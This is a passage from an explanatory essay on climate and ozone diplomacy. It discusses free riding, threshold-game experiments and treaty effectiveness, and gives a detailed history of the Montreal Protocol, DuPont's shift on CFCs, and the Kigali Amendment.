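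Barrett argues that a climate treaty needs broad participation, compliance and deep cuts all at once, and that securing one tends to make another harder to secure. For example, governments that face a credible penalty for missing their targets will try to negotiate easier ones.

The members could also try *side payments*, or paying an outsider to join. In the ten-country example, a seventh cut would be worth 6 to the six members combined, while the outsider making it would need only 4.5 in compensation. If all six contributed equally, each would pay 0.75 for a benefit of 1. But if one refused, the other five could pay 0.9 each and still gain. Every member would prefer to be the one that refuses, so the free-rider problem would apply to the payments instead of the cuts.

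Barrett also concludes, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, that payments alone hardly change what a treaty can achieve when it has to enforce itself. Payments are more likely to work when few countries are involved. Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues, in *Intergovernmental Institutions*, describe a 1911 treaty under which Russia and the United States paid Canada and Japan to stop hunting fur seals. With only two countries paying, neither could expect many others to cover its share.

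### Countries with different things to lose

Some countries have much better reasons to act than others. Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta proposed in 1994 that a government's position in environmental talks depends mainly on how badly the problem would harm its country and how much cutting the country's pollution would cost.

| | Cutting is cheap | Cutting is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Very vulnerable** | Pusher: wants a strict treaty | Intermediate: wants action but fears the bill |
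| **Not very vulnerable** | Bystander: has little at stake either way | Dragger: resists a strict treaty |

Small island states, which emit little and may lose much of their land, are the clearest pushers on climate change. If the damage estimates that Posner and Sunstein reproduced are roughly right, India is an intermediate, because it would suffer more than most countries but still gets most of its electricity from coal. Russia, which would gain slightly from moderate warming and exports oil and gas, is a dragger. A country can take different positions on different problems. By the calculations Sunstein cites, the United States had good reason to be a pusher on the ozone treaty and a dragger on Kyoto.

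Inequality of this kind can help. If one of the ten countries gained 6 from each cut instead of 1, it would make its own cut without a treaty, because its benefit would exceed the cost of 5.5. But this would not help the world if the most vulnerable countries had hardly any emissions to cut, as is roughly true of the island states.

Governments in all four groups can agree about the science and the harm to the world as a whole, because vulnerability here means only the harm to their own country. They know less about that harm than about the rest of the danger, so some may not know which group they belong to. National interest also does not explain every position. Norway is cold and earns part of its income from oil and gas, which should make it a dragger, yet it generally supports strict climate targets.

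### Experiments with real money

Because the climate talks can't be rerun, economists pay people to play games with a similar structure. Manfred Milinski and colleagues published one of the best known in 2008. They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. Players could not talk to each other. If the group had collected €120 by the end, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, everyone risked losing all of it.

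The researchers varied the risk that players would lose their remaining money if the group failed. A player who paid a fair share of €20 would keep the other €20 if the group succeeded. A player who paid nothing in a group that failed would keep an average of €4 at a 90 per cent risk, €20 at a 50 per cent risk and €36 at a 10 per cent risk.

| Risk of losing the savings | Groups that reached the target |
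|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 5 of 10 |
| 50 per cent | 1 of 10 |
| 10 per cent | 0 of 10 |

Paying made little sense when the risk was 10 per cent, so those failures are no surprise. At 90 per cent, reaching the target was plainly in everyone's interest, yet half the groups narrowly missed it. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated this game with some players starting on €20 and others on as much as €60, and the poorer players gave up a larger share of their money.

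For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and divided them into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at 10 cents and ten at €1. Every chip bought earned each member of the group 5 cents. But if the group bought fewer than a threshold number of chips, every player lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

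When the players knew both the threshold, 150 chips, and the size of the loss, eight groups out of ten reached the threshold. When they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, all ten did. In the other 20 groups, the players knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, and half of these groups did not know the size of the loss either. All 20 suffered the loss. They had proposed higher totals than the groups with a known threshold, but bought only about half as many chips.

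Uncertainty about the threshold gives each player a reason to hold back. With a known threshold of 150, a player whose nine partners each buy 15 chips can pay €6 for another 15 and avoid losing €15. With a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200, the group is certain to avoid the loss only if it buys 200 chips. But a player who buys one fewer of the expensive chips saves 95 cents, net of the 5 cents it would have earned her, and raises the risk of the loss by only one percentage point, which costs her 15 cents on average. Because every player can make the same calculation, the group buys fewer chips.

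Holding back stops being worthwhile when the range is narrow enough for one missing chip to matter:

€15 ÷ width of the range ≥ €0.95, which means a width of about 15.8 chips or less.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with 500 students and five ranges that had the same midpoint.

| Threshold, in chips | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
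|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down when the range widened from 10 to 20 chips, as the theory predicted. The other six groups in the 145 to 155 range still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss, while the groups with wider ranges had almost no chance. The top and bottom rows show the same percentages as the 2012 results, so the two experiments probably share those groups and do not independently confirm each other.

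When the threshold is certain, Barrett writes, "nature herself enforces an agreement", because anyone who holds back brings on the disaster. Uncertainty removes this deterrent. The players who failed agreed that the loss was real and on what would cause it, and half of them knew exactly how large it would be. So uncertainty about one feature of a danger can prevent people from agreeing on a remedy. Climate scientists have much less precise estimates than the successful groups had. The range of 145 to 155 is about 3 per cent either side of the middle, whereas the top of the estimated range for the Greenland ice sheet is nearly four times the bottom.

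### What the students can show about states

These experiments show how people behave when they face the incentives of the game, but not whether governments face those incentives. For a student, losing €15 is a minor setback. The people who decide climate policy are spending other people's money, can be voted out, and will deal with the same governments again next year. The ten students in a group also had identical accounts and identical losses, whereas no two countries have the same resources or face the same losses.

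The effects are therefore unlikely to be the same size in climate talks. In the 2012 experiment, the theory predicted that players with an uncertain threshold would buy no chips, but groups bought nearly 80 on average, partly because the first ten were so cheap. Differences between treatments are more informative, since the same kind of people played for the same stakes and only the threshold changed. Barrett and Dannenberg also never told the players that the game was about climate change, so the players' views on it could not have produced the result.

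Milinski accepts that real negotiations are much more complex but believes his game captures the basic interaction, according to the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?*. Diplomats talk more than his students could. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a later game of this type, in which groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and how they thought things were going. The committed free riders ignored the messages, but the messages helped the more public-spirited players keep contributing when the group fell behind.

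### The record of real treaties

Researchers in the Oslo-Seattle Project compared how well treaties had worked. They rated each problem as "benign" or "malign" by how far countries' interests conflicted. They also rated how well people understood the problem and how capable the institutions dealing with it were. They counted a treaty as successful if behaviour changed significantly compared with what would probably have happened without it.

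Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011) quote the project's main result in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*. For a fairly well understood problem with little conflict and capable institutions, the odds of success were nineteen to one, or a 95 per cent chance. For a malign problem, meaning one in which countries' interests conflict, that was also poorly understood and handled by weak institutions, the odds were one to eight, or about 11 per cent. Conflict did not by itself decide the outcome, but conflict and uncertainty together made success much less likely. The students likewise failed when a conflict of interest coincided with an uncertain threshold.

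The odds are less precise than they sound. The researchers studied only 14 sets of international rules, which they split into components and periods to get 44 cases, of which they could use 37. Two periods of the same whaling treaty are hardly independent evidence. Odds of nineteen to one would take at least twenty cases to observe directly, more than half the sample, so the figure is probably an estimate from a statistical model. The researchers also based their ratings on the project's own case studies, and someone who knows that a treaty succeeded may be inclined to remember the problem as easy.

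Breitmeier and colleagues compare the Oslo-Seattle project with a larger database of 23 sets of rules. The database gives some grounds for optimism, because countries often achieved their treaties' stated goals, even when decisions required consensus. They were less successful at solving the underlying problems, and a treaty with modest goals can easily meet them without solving the problem. Both datasets include the ozone treaties, but the Oslo-Seattle sample does not include the climate treaties.

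### Whether free riding is the wrong explanation

The ten-country model treats each country as a single decision-maker with a single set of costs and benefits, but real governments have to deal with people who would gain from climate policy and others who would lose. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that conflict between these groups explains climate policy better than free riding does. If fear of free riders were holding governments back, they reasoned, governments would act only when others did too. But governments have adopted climate policies regardless of what others were doing, and whether or not a treaty existed to address free riding.

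When a government says it won't cut emissions because its rivals won't, that may be its real reason, or it may be repeating the most respectable argument available to its coal and oil companies. It would refuse in either case, so we can't tell from the refusal which explanation is right.

American policy on the Paris Agreement supports Aklin and Mildenberger's argument. The United States withdrew, rejoined and withdrew again as the presidency passed between two parties that draw support from different industries and regions. Neither the American share of the benefits nor the behaviour of other countries changed enough to account for these reversals, so a model with one payoff for the whole United States cannot explain them.

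Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg replied in 2023 that Aklin and Mildenberger had misunderstood what free riding implies. A free rider does less than would be best for everyone, but it need not copy its neighbours. In the ten-country example, a country outside a treaty does best by not cutting, whether none of the others cut or all nine do. If cuts were cheap enough to be worth making alone, it would cut in either case. So if governments take no notice of each other, that is not evidence against free riding. In some versions of the model, countries do less when others do more, because the remaining damage is smaller.

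This reply rescues the theory from one test but makes it harder to prove wrong. Better evidence comes from governments that said in advance what they would do if others joined them. Barrett (2008) lists several such offers from Europe. In 1992 the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy on condition that other rich countries adopt one too. They refused, and it dropped the tax. Before Kyoto it offered to cut emissions by 15 per cent if the others would match it, and settled for 8 per cent. In 2007 the EU promised to cut its emissions by 20 per cent by 2020 whatever anyone else did, and by 30 per cent if other industrialised countries made comparable cuts. It never adopted the 30 per cent target.

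Other countries' behaviour thus seems to have mattered for the last 10 percentage points but not the first 20. European industry had also lobbied hard against the carbon tax, so even the clearest of these cases has a domestic explanation. The two accounts are more compatible than the disagreement between them suggests. Domestic politics largely determines how burdensome a cut looks to the government making it, and free riding can then explain why even a willing government stops short of what would be best for the world.

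Free riding and domestic opposition call for different remedies. A tariff on countries outside a treaty is aimed at free riding, and might do little to persuade a government that would lose the next election in its mining towns if it joined. Paying for the miners' pensions and retraining might do more, and no other country would have to agree to it.

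## How governments agreed on a remedy for ozone depletion

Governments trying to protect the ozone layer had to overcome free riding and opposition from chemical companies at home. Even so, they agreed on a treaty limiting ozone-depleting chemicals only thirteen years after the first scientific warning, and three years later they agreed to stop making them altogether.

| Year | Scientists | Companies | Governments |
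|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their theory | CFC makers call it speculative | – |
| 1978 | – | American spray makers switch to other propellants | The United States bans CFCs in most sprays |
| 1985 | A British team reports the ozone hole (May) | – | The Vienna Convention sets no limits (March) |
| 1986 | NASA and the WMO warn of large losses if CFC use keeps growing | DuPont supports an international limit (September) | Serious talks on limits begin (December) |
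| 1987 | Flights over Antarctica link the hole to chlorine (first results 30 September) | – | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol (16 September) |
| 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel reports (15 March) | DuPont says it will stop making CFCs (24 March) | The US Senate approves the treaty (14 March) |
| 1990 | – | Commercial production of a new refrigerant begins | Governments agree in London to end CFC production by 2000 |

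### A decade of deadlock

When Molina and Rowland published their theory, scientists had only recently linked ozone loss to skin cancer. One estimate from 1971 was that losing 1 per cent of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases a year. Sunstein describes the reaction in the United States, which then used almost half of the world's CFCs. CFC producers argued that a year's delay would do no harm, but the press covered the theory heavily and Americans cut their purchases of spray cans by more than half. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs as propellants in all but essential sprays. Grundmann notes that the ban cost little because manufacturers already had alternatives, including butane, pump sprays and roll-on deodorants.

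Most European governments did not follow. Their voters cared less about the ozone layer, and their chemical companies warned of tens of thousands of job losses. The British government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest CFC producers, whose exports earned the country foreign currency. In 1980 the European Community promised to use 30 per cent less CFC in sprays than in 1976 and to build no new production capacity. The capacity limit had little effect because existing factories were running well below full output.

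American enthusiasm also faded, partly because the danger seemed to be shrinking. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy more than 16 per cent of the ozone. By 1984 it had lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent. Members of the American delegation to the international talks said in 1982 that they would not have banned the sprays if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then.

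The United States changed its position again in 1983 and asked other countries to ban CFCs in sprays. The Europeans proposed a limit on production capacity instead. Each side was proposing a rule it had already adopted, so it would have had to change almost nothing itself. The two sides were still deadlocked when they signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, which is one reason it contains no limits on CFCs.

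### From the ozone hole to Montreal

Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. No model had predicted this. The public was alarmed, but nobody could yet explain the hole. Some scientists blamed chlorine, while others thought winds or the solar cycle might be responsible. The negotiators largely kept the hole out of their formal arguments and relied more on the 1986 NASA and WMO assessment, which dealt with the slower loss of ozone around the world.

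The Reagan administration was divided. The EPA wanted deep cuts, but the White House budget office thought they would cost too much. In May 1987 newspapers reported that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, had suggested people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The president's Council of Economic Advisers decided the dispute when it found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the cuts would cost, even by the industry's own estimates. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution calling for an immediate freeze, a cut of at least half and eventually the "virtual elimination" of the chemicals.

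The American delegation proposed an eventual cut of 95 per cent. Canada, New Zealand, Finland and Norway also wanted strict limits, but the European Community, led by Britain, France and Italy, offered only a freeze. The Community's position softened in the summer of 1987, after Britain left the group of three countries that led its negotiations and West Germany, which wanted deeper cuts, joined.

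More than sixty countries sent delegates to Montreal that September. They agreed to freeze the use of CFCs and halve it by 1998, and to freeze the use of *halons*, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Halving CFCs was a compromise between the American and European proposals, but it also had some scientific support because, based on models, it seemed enough to keep ozone losses small. Edward Parson, whose history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) Sunstein draws on, gives most of the credit to a group of American officials who kept pressing their extreme proposal through months of opposition at home and abroad.

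### What governments knew when they signed

On the day of the signing, scientists were still flying instruments through the ozone hole from a base in southern Chile. They found that ozone was lowest where a form of chlorine released by CFCs was highest, and they published their first results two weeks later. The Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than a hundred scientists convened by NASA, reported the following March, the day after the Senate approved the treaty. It found that ozone over the northern mid-latitudes, where most Americans and Europeans live, had already fallen about 2 or 3 per cent since 1969.

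The panel reported six months after the negotiations that led to Montreal had ended, so Sunstein is wrong to write that it helped pave the way for them. Grundmann gets the order right and adds that the panel agreed on the global decline without agreeing on its causes. That is a fair description of its findings on the global decline, which it attributed "wholly or in part" to CFCs and other gases. But the panel was much more confident that chlorine from CFCs had caused the hole over Antarctica.

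The governments that met in Montreal in 1987 had weaker evidence about the cause of ozone depletion than governments in Paris in 2015 had about the cause of climate change. By 2015 the IPCC had already called human influence "extremely likely" to be the main cause of warming. Some of the governments in Montreal did not claim to be convinced. European officials had accused the Americans of "scare-mongering" in 1985, but two years later their governments signed a treaty to halve their use of CFCs.

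This comparison has limits, since nobody seriously disputed the basic chemistry and, as Dimitrov noted, the harm to people's health was well understood. Governments were willing to act before they had proof of damage partly because CFCs last so long in the air. Supporters of strict limits argued that waiting for proof would require even more expensive measures later.

Firmer science did matter for the next agreement. Evidence gathered after the signing showed that halving CFCs would not be enough to close the hole. The European Community backed a full phase-out in early 1989, and in June 1990 Britain hosted the London meeting where governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000. Grundmann's argument that knowledge does not lead naturally to action describes 1987 well but the following three years less well, because both the European governments and DuPont changed their positions soon after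 the evidence improved.

### What the United States expected to gain

Sunstein reproduces the EPA's contemporary estimates of what the treaty would do for the United States.

| Billions of 1985 dollars | Every country carries out the treaty | The United States acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

If the EPA was right, the United States would have gained $65 for every dollar it spent, even if no other country had acted. This is like the case in the ten-country example of free riding where a cut is so cheap that a country makes it without a treaty. But the United States still had a strong reason to want a treaty, because other countries' participation was worth another $2.2 trillion to it at no extra cost.

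Most of the benefit came from avoiding skin cancer. The EPA projected that, without controls, ozone loss would cause more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165, along with more than 25 million cases of cataracts. Halving CFCs would reduce these to about 200,000 deaths and two million cases. Because many of the deaths were more than a century away, the estimated benefit depended heavily on the discount rate, and the EPA chose a low one. Sunstein says this can be read as some altruism towards future generations, though only of Americans.

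The EPA also had to assume what would happen without a treaty. It projected that the world would lose 15.7 per cent of its ozone by 2050 and half of it by 2100. If the United States acted alone, the loss would be 10.4 per cent in 2050 but 49 per cent in 2100, because growing use of ozone-depleting chemicals elsewhere would eventually cancel out the American cuts. With the treaty, the loss would be less than 2 per cent in both years. Governments seem very unlikely to have let half the ozone layer disappear without acting, so the EPA probably credited the treaty with preventing some harm that a later treaty would have prevented anyway.

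A 1997 Canadian study allows a rough check on the EPA's estimate. Working from it, Sunstein puts the worldwide benefits between 1987 and 2060 at about $1.1 trillion, less than a third of what the EPA expected for the United States alone. The study counts 333,500 avoided skin cancer deaths worldwide, compared with the EPA's five million in the United States. Most of this difference arises because the study stops counting in 2060, while the EPA counted to 2165. The costs are also higher, at $235 billion, so the world gains about $5 for every dollar spent, compared with $170 for Americans in the EPA's estimate.

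Sunstein acknowledges that all these numbers are questionable and that the EPA may have had an interest in showing the treaty was worthwhile. But the benefits would exceed the cost even if they were much smaller. Raising the discount rate from 1 to 5 per cent shrinks harm a century away almost fiftyfold, and a fiftieth of the EPA's estimate of the total benefit is still about $72 billion, more than three times the cost. No plausible discount rate would have made the treaty look like a bad deal for the United States, whereas the estimates for Kyoto make it look like a bad deal at some plausible rates.

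The case was also easy to explain to voters, who knew what skin cancer was and many of whom enjoyed sunbathing. Protecting them required little sacrifice. Most senators probably cared less about the figures for 2165 than about the fact that the disease was frightening and industry was no longer seriously resisting.

### How the treaty divides the work

In the ozone treaty, governments eventually settled all five of the questions that climate negotiators have struggled to settle together. They decided how much to cut in two steps, agreeing first to cut by half and then completely. They decided how to cut by giving each country a limit on its total use of a group of chemicals, weighted by how much ozone each one destroys, so a country could start with whichever uses were easiest to give up. The limit covered imports as well as production, so a country could not comply by closing its factories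 and buying CFCs from abroad.

The hardest question was which countries should cut. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for more than 90 per cent of its CFCs. But if poorer countries had no limits, production could move there. The delegates gave developing countries with low CFC use ten extra years before they had to make the same cuts as everyone else. Until then, their use could grow as long as it stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person a year. The Kyoto Protocol never required developing countries to make the same cuts as everyone else.

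Extra time did not persuade China or India to sign in 1987. Judging by the EPA's figures, they had less reason to join than the United States, since skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin. They also did not want to pay American and European companies for substitutes for chemicals that the same companies had sold them. In London in 1990, governments therefore created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching. If a factory in a developing country has to replace the equipment it uses to fill refrigerators, for example, the fund can pay for the new equipment but not for the refrigerators. Developing and developed countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund.

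The fund started with $160 million for three years, and donors promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Sunstein puts the initial figure at $400 million, but either sum was small for the countries paying it. The White House at first refused to contribute new money because it feared that developing countries would demand the same for climate change. It agreed to contribute shortly before the London meeting, but the treaty now includes a statement that the fund does not set a precedent for other environmental problems.

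Developing countries made up more than half of the countries represented in Montreal, and without them the ozone treaty would have failed in the long run. Grundmann understates their importance when he writes that they played no role in the treaty, unlike in the climate negotiations. But he is right that they were easier to accommodate. They used few CFCs in 1987, so the rich countries were mostly paying them not to start.

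To discourage countries from staying out, the treaty requires its members to restrict trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty's taking effect, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them and importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. These restrictions apply to countries that have not joined, although Sunstein describes them as sanctions for countries that do not comply. A non-member that can show it is meeting the treaty's limits is exempt, so the restrictions penalize only free riders. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, had a good reason to join, and did so in 1992.

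Governments still disagree about how much the trade restrictions mattered. They have rarely had to use the restrictions, which could mean that the threat worked or that nearly every country would have joined without it. Barrett, in his comparison of Montreal and Kyoto, puts more weight on enforcement than Sunstein does. The American figures support Sunstein's view, because a country that gains from acting alone does not need to be threatened. Barrett's explanation is more convincing for a country like South Korea, which had valuable exports and less to fear from skin cancer.

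The treaty is also unusually easy to tighten. Expert panels report to its members at least every four years on the science, the effects of ozone loss and the available technology. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) describes how 74 people, nearly all of them scientists, approved the summary of that year's assessment line by line, whereas in the IPCC government delegates do this. Members can then vote to speed up the timetable for a chemical the treaty already covers. The change needs a two-thirds majority overall, as well as a majority among both developed and developing countries, and it binds every member without further ratification. Governments have so far decided by consensus, but a country that objects knows it could be outvoted, which could not happen at a climate COP.

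Adding a new chemical takes longer because each country has to ratify the amendment. Even so, governments strengthened the treaty seven times between 1990 and 2016. In 1992 they brought the end of CFC production in rich countries forward from 2000 to 1996. A government that doubted the science in 1987 could therefore accept a modest cut, knowing that members would revisit it as they learned more.

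### What companies could sell in 1987

Cheap substitutes for CFCs were available for some uses but not for most, though many people cite their availability to explain the agreement.

| Use | Available in 1987 | What replaced CFCs or halons later |
|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | Butane and propane, pumps, roll-ons | The same products |
| Refrigerators and car air conditioners | Nothing that worked in existing designs | HFC-134a from 1990, and isobutane in many refrigerators |
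| Insulating foam | Few good alternatives | HCFCs, then mostly pentane and HFCs |
| Cleaning circuit boards | Water or other solvents for some jobs | Solvents made from citrus and wood, and soldering that needs no cleaning |
| Fire extinguishers (halons) | Nothing as good for aircraft and computer rooms | Other gases, water mist and recycled halons |

Butane was a cheaper propellant for sprays than CFCs, although it is flammable. About half the CFCs used in the European Community in the mid-1980s still went into sprays, so European countries could make much of the promised 50 per cent cut by switching to butane, as American manufacturers had already done. This helps explain why governments that doubted the science were willing to sign the treaty.

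For other uses, chemists at least knew which compounds might replace CFCs. *Hydrochlorofluorocarbons* (HCFCs) resemble CFCs but contain hydrogen, so most of what is emitted breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere. One of them, HCFC-22, had been used to cool homes for decades. *Hydrofluorocarbons* (HFCs) contain no chlorine, so they do almost no harm to ozone. The most promising was HFC-134a, but in 1987 no company produced it commercially, and toxicologists had not finished testing it.

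HFC-134a therefore had no market price in 1987. Producers expected it to cost several times as much as CFC-12, the usual refrigerant, which sold for less than a dollar a pound. But a car's air conditioner held about three pounds, so even if the new chemical cost five times as much, it would add only about $10 to the price of a car. Redesigning the compressor and hoses would cost more, though carmakers could spread that expense over millions of cars.

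Governments also made CFCs more expensive. In January 1990 the United States began taxing the most common ones at $1.37 a pound, more than the chemicals themselves had cost, and by 1995 the tax had risen to $5.35 a pound. An alternative that had looked far too expensive in 1987 could now compete on price.

Some of the alternatives to CFCs that companies found after the signing saved them money. Electronics firms had insisted that they could not clean circuit boards without CFC-113. In January 1988, four months after the signing, the telephone company AT&T and a small chemical firm called Petroferm announced that a solvent derived from citrus fruit and wood could replace it for much of this cleaning. Other firms changed their soldering so that the boards did not need cleaning. The Canadian manufacturer Northern Telecom reported spending about $1 million on the change and saving about $4 million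 on solvent and waste disposal.

### Whether the substitutes or the rules came first

Sunstein says that American companies began to change their position in 1986, apparently because they had made "significant progress in producing safe substitutes". Some Europeans suspected that the Americans had developed these substitutes in secret and wanted a treaty to create a market for them. On this view, the treaty became possible because technology had already made compliance cheap.

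Parson puts the events in a different order. DuPont had identified the most promising replacements by the late 1970s, but it stopped most of its research around 1980, when it no longer expected strict regulation. It resumed the work in 1986 because regulation seemed likely again, not because it had made a breakthrough. DuPont said that year that it could bring substitutes to market in about five years if there was enough demand, and only regulation was likely to create that demand, since no customer would choose to pay several times as much for a refrigerant.

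NOAA's assessment supports Parson, finding that the treaty's controls stimulated the development of HCFCs and then HFCs. The scientists who wrote it advise the treaty's members, so they may be inclined to credit the treaty, but the dates support their finding. Commercial production of HFC-134a began three years after the signing, and firms announced the new solvents only once they knew that CFC-113 would become scarce. If DuPont had been hiding a finished product, it would have had good reason to start selling it in 1987.

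But the rules also depended on which substitutes were available. The first use of CFCs that the United States banned was the one with the cheapest substitutes. In Montreal, governments agreed to halve CFCs, many of which they could replace or do without, but only to freeze halons, for which they had no good alternative. In 1990, when replacements were much closer to being ready, they agreed to end production of both. It is hard to imagine Reagan signing the treaty if DuPont had told him that nothing could replace CFCs in refrigerators at any price.

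In 1987 governments had a cheap substitute for use in sprays and good reason to expect substitutes for most other uses. That was enough for them to agree on a 50 per cent cut. The cut gave companies a reason to develop products that made a complete phase-out affordable, so governments could agree to one in London with less guesswork about the cost. Cheap substitutes therefore helped governments agree on a remedy, but many of those substitutes existed only because governments had already agreed to the first cut.

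### Why DuPont changed sides

Companies may also have had commercial reasons to want regulation. CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales and were not very profitable. If a treaty banned them, customers would have to buy more expensive substitutes, which DuPont had more experience with than most of its competitors. Its American rivals would face the same rules anyway, and a treaty would extend those rules to its European rivals.

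Grundmann emphasises this last point. American producers had complained since the spray-can ban that it gave European companies an unfair advantage, and Europe had overtaken the United States as the largest source of CFCs. By 1986 the American producers faced the possibility of further American limits that their foreign competitors could ignore, so even a company that expected to lose money from regulation would prefer its rivals to lose some too. DuPont warned that an agreement needed to be as broad as possible, because otherwise production would move to countries that had not signed.

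However, DuPont's behaviour does not fit the idea of a long-planned commercial coup. In 1986 it supported only a limit on growth, and it opposed the deep cuts the American delegation wanted. In early March 1988, after three senators reminded DuPont of its old promise to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful, its chairman replied that the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions. DuPont reversed this position less than three weeks later, nine days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported. Sunstein mentions the company's pledge to phase out CFCs alongside its shift in 1986, which makes the change look smoother than it was.

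DuPont most likely had different motives at different times. Fear of rules that applied only to American companies can explain why it accepted an international limit in 1986, but not its sudden change in March 1988, when the scientific evidence had grown stronger but the threat of regulation had not increased much. DuPont's scientists had taken part in the research and trusted it, and the company had to consider its reputation and possible lawsuits. By then it also had a good prospect of selling the replacements, so keeping its promise was not very expensive.

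ICI made a similar change a little later. It had helped persuade the British government to oppose strict controls, but by 1990 it saw a commercial opportunity in substitutes and was building plants to make HFC-134a. HCFCs and HFCs replaced only a minority of the CFCs that people would otherwise have used, because many former customers switched to products that the chemical industry did not sell, reduced leaks or recycled their refrigerant.

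DuPont and ICI made both CFCs and their replacements, so they could lose one market and gain part of another. Only five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, according to figures Grundmann cites from the political scientist Robert Falkner. Governments therefore had very few opponents to win over, and could offer them a new market in return without spending public money.

### The ozone layer today

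Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaties. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the ozone hole appeared. They fall slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades, and old refrigerators and foam are still releasing more.

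In the 2022 assessment, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 across the rest of the world. They could already see ozone recovering over the Antarctic, but had only limited evidence that total ozone was recovering elsewhere. In the lower stratosphere outside the polar regions, ozone was not increasing, although they had projected an increase using their models. The next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

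The size of the ozone hole varies confusingly from year to year. It was unusually small in 2025, but NOAA (2026) ranks this year's as the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. A powerful polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica, kept conditions ideal for ozone loss over a larger area than usual. NASA's Paul Newman estimates that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000. In recent years the hole has also formed later in the season, which he takes as a sign of recovery.

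Countries still emit some of the chemicals, in some cases legally. The treaty exempts CFCs and similar substances that factories use as *feedstocks*, or ingredients for making other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that governments allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that production would decline. Instead, production has grown, and about 3.6 per cent typically escapes. Reimann and colleagues estimate that if this continues, the ozone layer over the mid-latitudes will recover about seven years late.

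There has also been some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, although countries had supposedly stopped producing it by 2010. They traced at least half of the unexpected emissions to eastern China, and emissions then fell substantially. This shows that the treaty's members can respond to a violation once they detect it, but large parts of the world have no monitoring stations close enough to identify a source.

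At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, members discussed new stations but could not agree on how the host countries would operate them. They also failed to agree on stronger measures against illegal trade. After negotiating into the early hours of the final Saturday, they agreed on a budget of $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new and the rest is left over from earlier years. The fund now pays mostly for work on the chemicals that replaced CFCs.

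## Whether cheap substitutes are enough

People who credit cheap substitutes for the ozone treaty often expect climate change to follow the same course once clean technology is cheap enough. Set out in steps, their argument runs:

1. A substitute for the hazardous product becomes cheap.
2. Acting on the danger therefore costs little.
3. When acting costs little, governments stop disputing who should pay.
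4. Once they stop disputing the cost, they make binding commitments.

CFCs fit the argument only loosely, since governments agreed on the first cut in CFCs while many of the substitutes were still in the laboratory. They are also a poor test of the argument, because people devised it to explain what happened with CFCs. Two later cases, clean electricity and the gases that replaced CFCs, are more useful.

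### The Kigali Amendment

HFCs hardly harm the ozone layer, but some warm the planet thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. By 2016 the world's use of them was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Researchers later projected that without new limits, HFC emissions would almost triple between 2020 and 2050. In October 2016, after seven years of talks, the members of the ozone treaty met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut HFCs as well. They had never before used the treaty against chemicals that do not deplete ozone.

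| Countries | First limits | Final limit |
|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 10% cut in 2019, 40% in 2024 | 85% cut by 2036 |
| Most developing countries | Freeze in 2024, cuts from 2029 | 80% cut by 2045 |
| Ten hot countries, including India and Saudi Arabia | Freeze in 2028, cuts from 2032 | 85% cut by 2047 |

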